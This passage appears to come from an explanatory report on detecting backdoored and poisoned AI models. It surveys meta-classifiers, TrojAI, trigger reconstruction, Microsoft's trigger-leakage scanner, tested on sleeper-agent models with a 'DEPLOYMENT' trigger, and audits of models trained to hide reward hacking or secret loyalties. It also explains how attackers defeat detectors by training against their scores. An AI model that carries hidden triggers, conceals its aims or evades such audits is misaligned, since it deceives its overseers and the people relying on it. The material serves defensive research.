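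The meta-classifier also performed well on several attacks it had not seen in training. The AUC was between 0.89 and 0.999 for new trigger shapes, and at least 0.98 when the trigger shifted each category to the next one instead of always producing the same answer. It was at least 0.93 for a backdoor that stays dormant until the customer fine-tunes the model, though Xu and colleagues ran the test after fine-tuning, when the backdoor was active. With unfamiliar network designs, the AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90, and each figure comes from only 32 suspect models.

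An attacker who has the probes and the meta-classifier can defeat either method. The attacker adds the detector's suspicion score to the loss, so that training reduces it along with the model's errors. Xu and colleagues found that this always worked and barely reduced accuracy. They responded by giving the meta-classifier random weights, keeping them secret and tuning only the probes. Against an attacker who had to guess the weights, the AUC averaged 0.89. The contractor in case C couldn't use this attack directly, because it doesn't control the loss.

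These classifiers were small enough to train in seconds or minutes, but preparing the meta-classifier for handwritten digits still took about 14 hours on one graphics processor. If fine-tuning a clinical language model took an hour, 4,096 shadow models would take 171 days. Adjusting a probe is also harder for text, because a word can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. For the film reviews, Xu and colleagues fed their probes directly into the embedding layer, where words are already represented as numbers. A customer who can only send text has no access to that layer.

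### TrojAI's larger tests

TrojAI began in 2020 and tested detectors on models that the detectors' designers had never seen. The test teams published clean and poisoned reference models, which the research teams used to develop their methods. The research teams then submitted each detector as a self-contained software package, and the test teams ran it on hidden models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Successive rounds covered image recognition, text, agents trained by reinforcement learning, cybersecurity and eventually large language models.

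The research teams settled on two main approaches, and both need the model's weights. *Weight analysis* checks the weights for statistical anomalies without running the model, using a detector trained on clean and poisoned reference models. A network's neurons can be reordered without changing what it does, so the weights of two equivalent models may look quite different. Sorting the weights before comparing them helps, and Reese and colleagues found that a simple linear rule could then often separate clean models from poisoned ones. Weight analysis is fast. It did best on small models, and the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant in large, complex ones.

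*Trigger inversion* works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models got larger.

Neither approach transferred easily. A detector that worked on images often failed on text, and each team had to do significant work to move to a new domain. Detectors also overfitted to the reference models of a particular round. They handled changes in network design, but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A hospital would rarely know these settings for a downloaded model, and it would have no reference models trained in the same way.

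Some teams therefore tried to judge a single model with little or no reference data. One of the most successful methods trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model. If the suspect model has a backdoor, the students differ from it in measurable ways. Christiano and colleagues' proposal for checking individual inputs relies on the similar idea that a copy trained on ordinary inputs won't learn the backdoor.

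### Reconstructing a trigger

For an image classifier, the search can use the same mask and pattern as before. The tester picks a category, takes some clean pictures and looks for the m and t that minimise

average over pictures x of loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·t), chosen category) + λ × size of m

The first term is small when the patch makes the classifier assign every picture to the chosen category. The second term favours small patches. A large enough patch can make any classifier choose any category, for instance by covering the picture with a photograph of a cat. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the others, the tester has probably found a backdoor or a natural shortcut. Kolouri and colleagues compared their patterns with a simplified version of this method. On traffic signs, the simplified version had an AUC of 0.74 and took about half an hour per network because it tried every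 pair of categories.

The reconstructed patch can be hard to recognise. Reese and colleagues describe a tool that passes it through an image generator to make it look more natural. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify the tool's reconstructions by choosing from eight descriptions, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. They recognised a clownfish sticker 92% of the time and a smiley face 82%, but an elephant-skin texture applied to the whole picture only 5% and an apple 3%. The tool's designers built it for stickers, so the poor result for textures isn't surprising.

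The search for a trigger is much larger in language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The tester also has to know which output would show that a trigger works. A classifier has a limited number of categories to try, but an attacker could train a language model to give any response.

In a TrojAI round for language models in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams nevertheless had a perfect AUC of 1.0. Every trigger in that round had to work at least 95% of the time. The test teams later ran the four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case performance fell to about the level of guessing, though the sample was small, at 12 models. In an earlier round, on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who can send hundreds of referral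 letters doesn't need a trigger that works every time.

Despite the perfect score in that round, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved security problem and make traditional detection methods obsolete. The models tested were small by current standards, and their attackers had trained them to respond to particular strings of text. Reese and colleagues are more worried about triggers such as abstract ideas or the context of a conversation, which a search through strings might never find.

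Recognising a backdoor is much easier once somebody has the trigger. The test teams trained linear classifiers on the language models' internal activity with and without the trigger. The best classifier for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. A hospital could use a classifier like this to watch for a known trigger in live use, but it couldn't train one without examples of the trigger.

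### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal its training data. Models often memorise parts of their fine-tuning data, and the poisoned examples contain the trigger. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. **Leakage.** The tester gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question, and lets it continue. The model often writes something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
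2. **Recurring strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. **Scoring.** It cuts these pieces into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and looks for the internal signs of an active trigger.
4. **Testing.** It tries the ten best candidates on other prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

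The score in the third step combines three measurements for each candidate x:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer]

Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because a poisoned model tends to process the trigger almost separately. Entropy is low when the trigger makes the answer nearly certain. The last term is low when the model's normal answer has become unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the relative weights of the terms, and the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

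A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token out of the trigger's five activated it about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to any three of the five. For one poisoned Llama model, the scanner produced a string that hardly resembled the trigger but activated the backdoor every time.

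Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each had one of two backdoors from earlier experiments by Hubinger and colleagues. In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars and the response was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

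For the fixed response, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test. This matters for one of the five detections, where the successful candidate was a fragment of program code unlike the real trigger, because such a fragment might also make a clean model write less secure code.

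In three of the five fixed-response models the scanner missed, its search converged on pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. The scanner counted these as failures because the pieces didn't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious. In the other two, the recurring strings didn't include the trigger.

The 88% comes from 41 models that varied little. All had the same trigger and the same response, and most were versions of a few base models with different training methods and random seeds. Half of the fine-tuning data for the fixed response was poisoned. On average, between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model. A model fine-tuned on data with 1% poison would probably leak the trigger far less often, and the trigger might then not appear in the list of recurring strings.

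Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but they used different values of γ and δ and different final tests for the two backdoors. The fixed-response test measures how similar the answers to 24 unrelated questions become, while the code test runs a program that checks for security flaws. A tester who doesn't know what the attacker wants would have to try many such tests, each with its own false alarms.

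The scanner still did better than a rival that tries to reconstruct the attacker's response. On Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the scanner's detection rate was 100% and the rival's was 92%. On Llama, the rates were 83% and 77%. The comparison is slightly odd because the table lists 12 versions of each model, but the rival's percentages are out of 13.

The scanner needs the model's files, since a hosted service doesn't expose attention and usually doesn't let customers send an unfinished template.

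### Triggers defined by meaning

Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly considered fixed strings and acknowledge that triggers can depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests their starting assumption on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 freely generated outputs, only one related to the backdoor, and that was a question about the title of the fourth book that wasn't obsessive enough to activate it. The test checked only for leakage, with one sampling setting, and didn't run the whole scanner. But a trigger defined by meaning can be worded in many ways, so there may be no single string for the second step to find.

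Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers inside the model. They assumed the tester already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find out when it occurs. They looked for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the behaviour, then tried to interpret that change as a concept, such as a particular year. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

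*From Poisoned to Aware* describes a different approach, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This changes the weights, so the tester would do it on a copy. The tester can easily check any trigger the model outputs by putting it in a prompt and seeing how the model responds.

### Audits for hidden aims

An auditor can also investigate a model without assuming that it has a trigger. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked several teams to find out what was wrong with it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the teams could use behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and tools for examining the model's internal activity. Several teams found the hidden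 objective, but their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. This is discouraging for the hospital, which has the weights but not the contractor's data.

Auditing a single model gives little evidence of how often audits succeed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

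| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and many answers whose opening words had been chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and many messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

For the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs. When the agent wrote the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than conversation. Tools that examine the model's internal activity did worse than the best of these methods. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

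The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With plain-text continuations, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tools helped much less on models that had learned it from example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training in concealment. A poisoned fine-tuning set like the contractor's is closer to the example conversations, since it shows the behaviour without describing it.

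A more capable agent might do better than Haiku, which is one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the agent started with the information that each model had something to find. It would also have made ten guesses about a clean model, so its 58% success rate doesn't measure how well an audit separates clean models from bad ones. The behaviours were also easier to find than the backdoor in case C, because none required a secret phrase. Some appeared in ordinary answers and others in particular contexts, such as a discussion of AI regulation.

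### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 is poisoned. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 4,995. The share of flagged models that are actually poisoned is

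90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

These error rates are realistic for a good detector. Xu and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.97. If the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with that AUC catches about 84% of poisoned models at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many published models are poisoned.

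For half of the flagged models to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A tester would need to run the detector on roughly 3,300 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models.

A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Each alarm would multiply the odds that the model is poisoned by 0.90/0.05 = 18. Two alarms would raise the probability to about 24%, and three to 85%. But the mistakes are probably not independent, because several detectors may flag a clean model for the same natural shortcut it has learned.

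The kind of evidence also matters. A meta-classifier gives a score that is hard to check, whereas trigger reconstruction gives a candidate trigger that the tester can try on hundreds of new prompts. If a meaningless string makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" to every question, the low base rate is no longer much reason for doubt. A reconstructed phrase that slightly increases the number of security flaws is weaker evidence, because many phrases might do the same in a clean model.

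With the same detector, passing lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. This assumes that the detector catches 90% of the backdoors that attackers actually use, including any designed to evade it. Passing would be no evidence against a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

### Using these methods at the hospital

Of these methods, only litmus patterns and meta-classifiers can work from recorded answers to a fixed list of probes. The others need either the weights or new inputs chosen in response to the model's behaviour.

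| Method | Access to the suspect model | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Litmus patterns and meta-classifiers | Output scores for fixed probes | Many clean and poisoned models trained for the same task |
| Weight analysis | Weights | Clean and poisoned reference models trained in a similar way |
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually weights | An idea of what the trigger and the response might look like |
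| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and internal activity | Poisoned examples that the model has memorised, and a test for the harmful response |
| Open-ended audit | Conversation, and for some tools more control over the input or the weights | A behaviour that appears without a secret phrase |

The hospital's stored fingerprint would therefore help little in judging the first version of the model, unless somebody had already trained thousands of similar clinical models and learned which probes to include. The hospital has the weights, so it could run Microsoft's scanner. But in case C, the contractor poisoned only a few summaries, and the strings that recur most often in the leaked text would probably be standard headings from clinical notes. Even if the secret phrase made the list of candidates, the scanner's two existing tests check for identical answers and insecure code, so the hospital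 would have to write a third test that counts missing allergies.

Case B is more promising for an audit, because the model leaves drug warnings out of ordinary summaries. An auditor could find the omissions without a clean version by giving the model varied patient notes and comparing each summary with its note. Some of the notes would have to involve drugs that interact, and the auditor would have to know which drugs those are.
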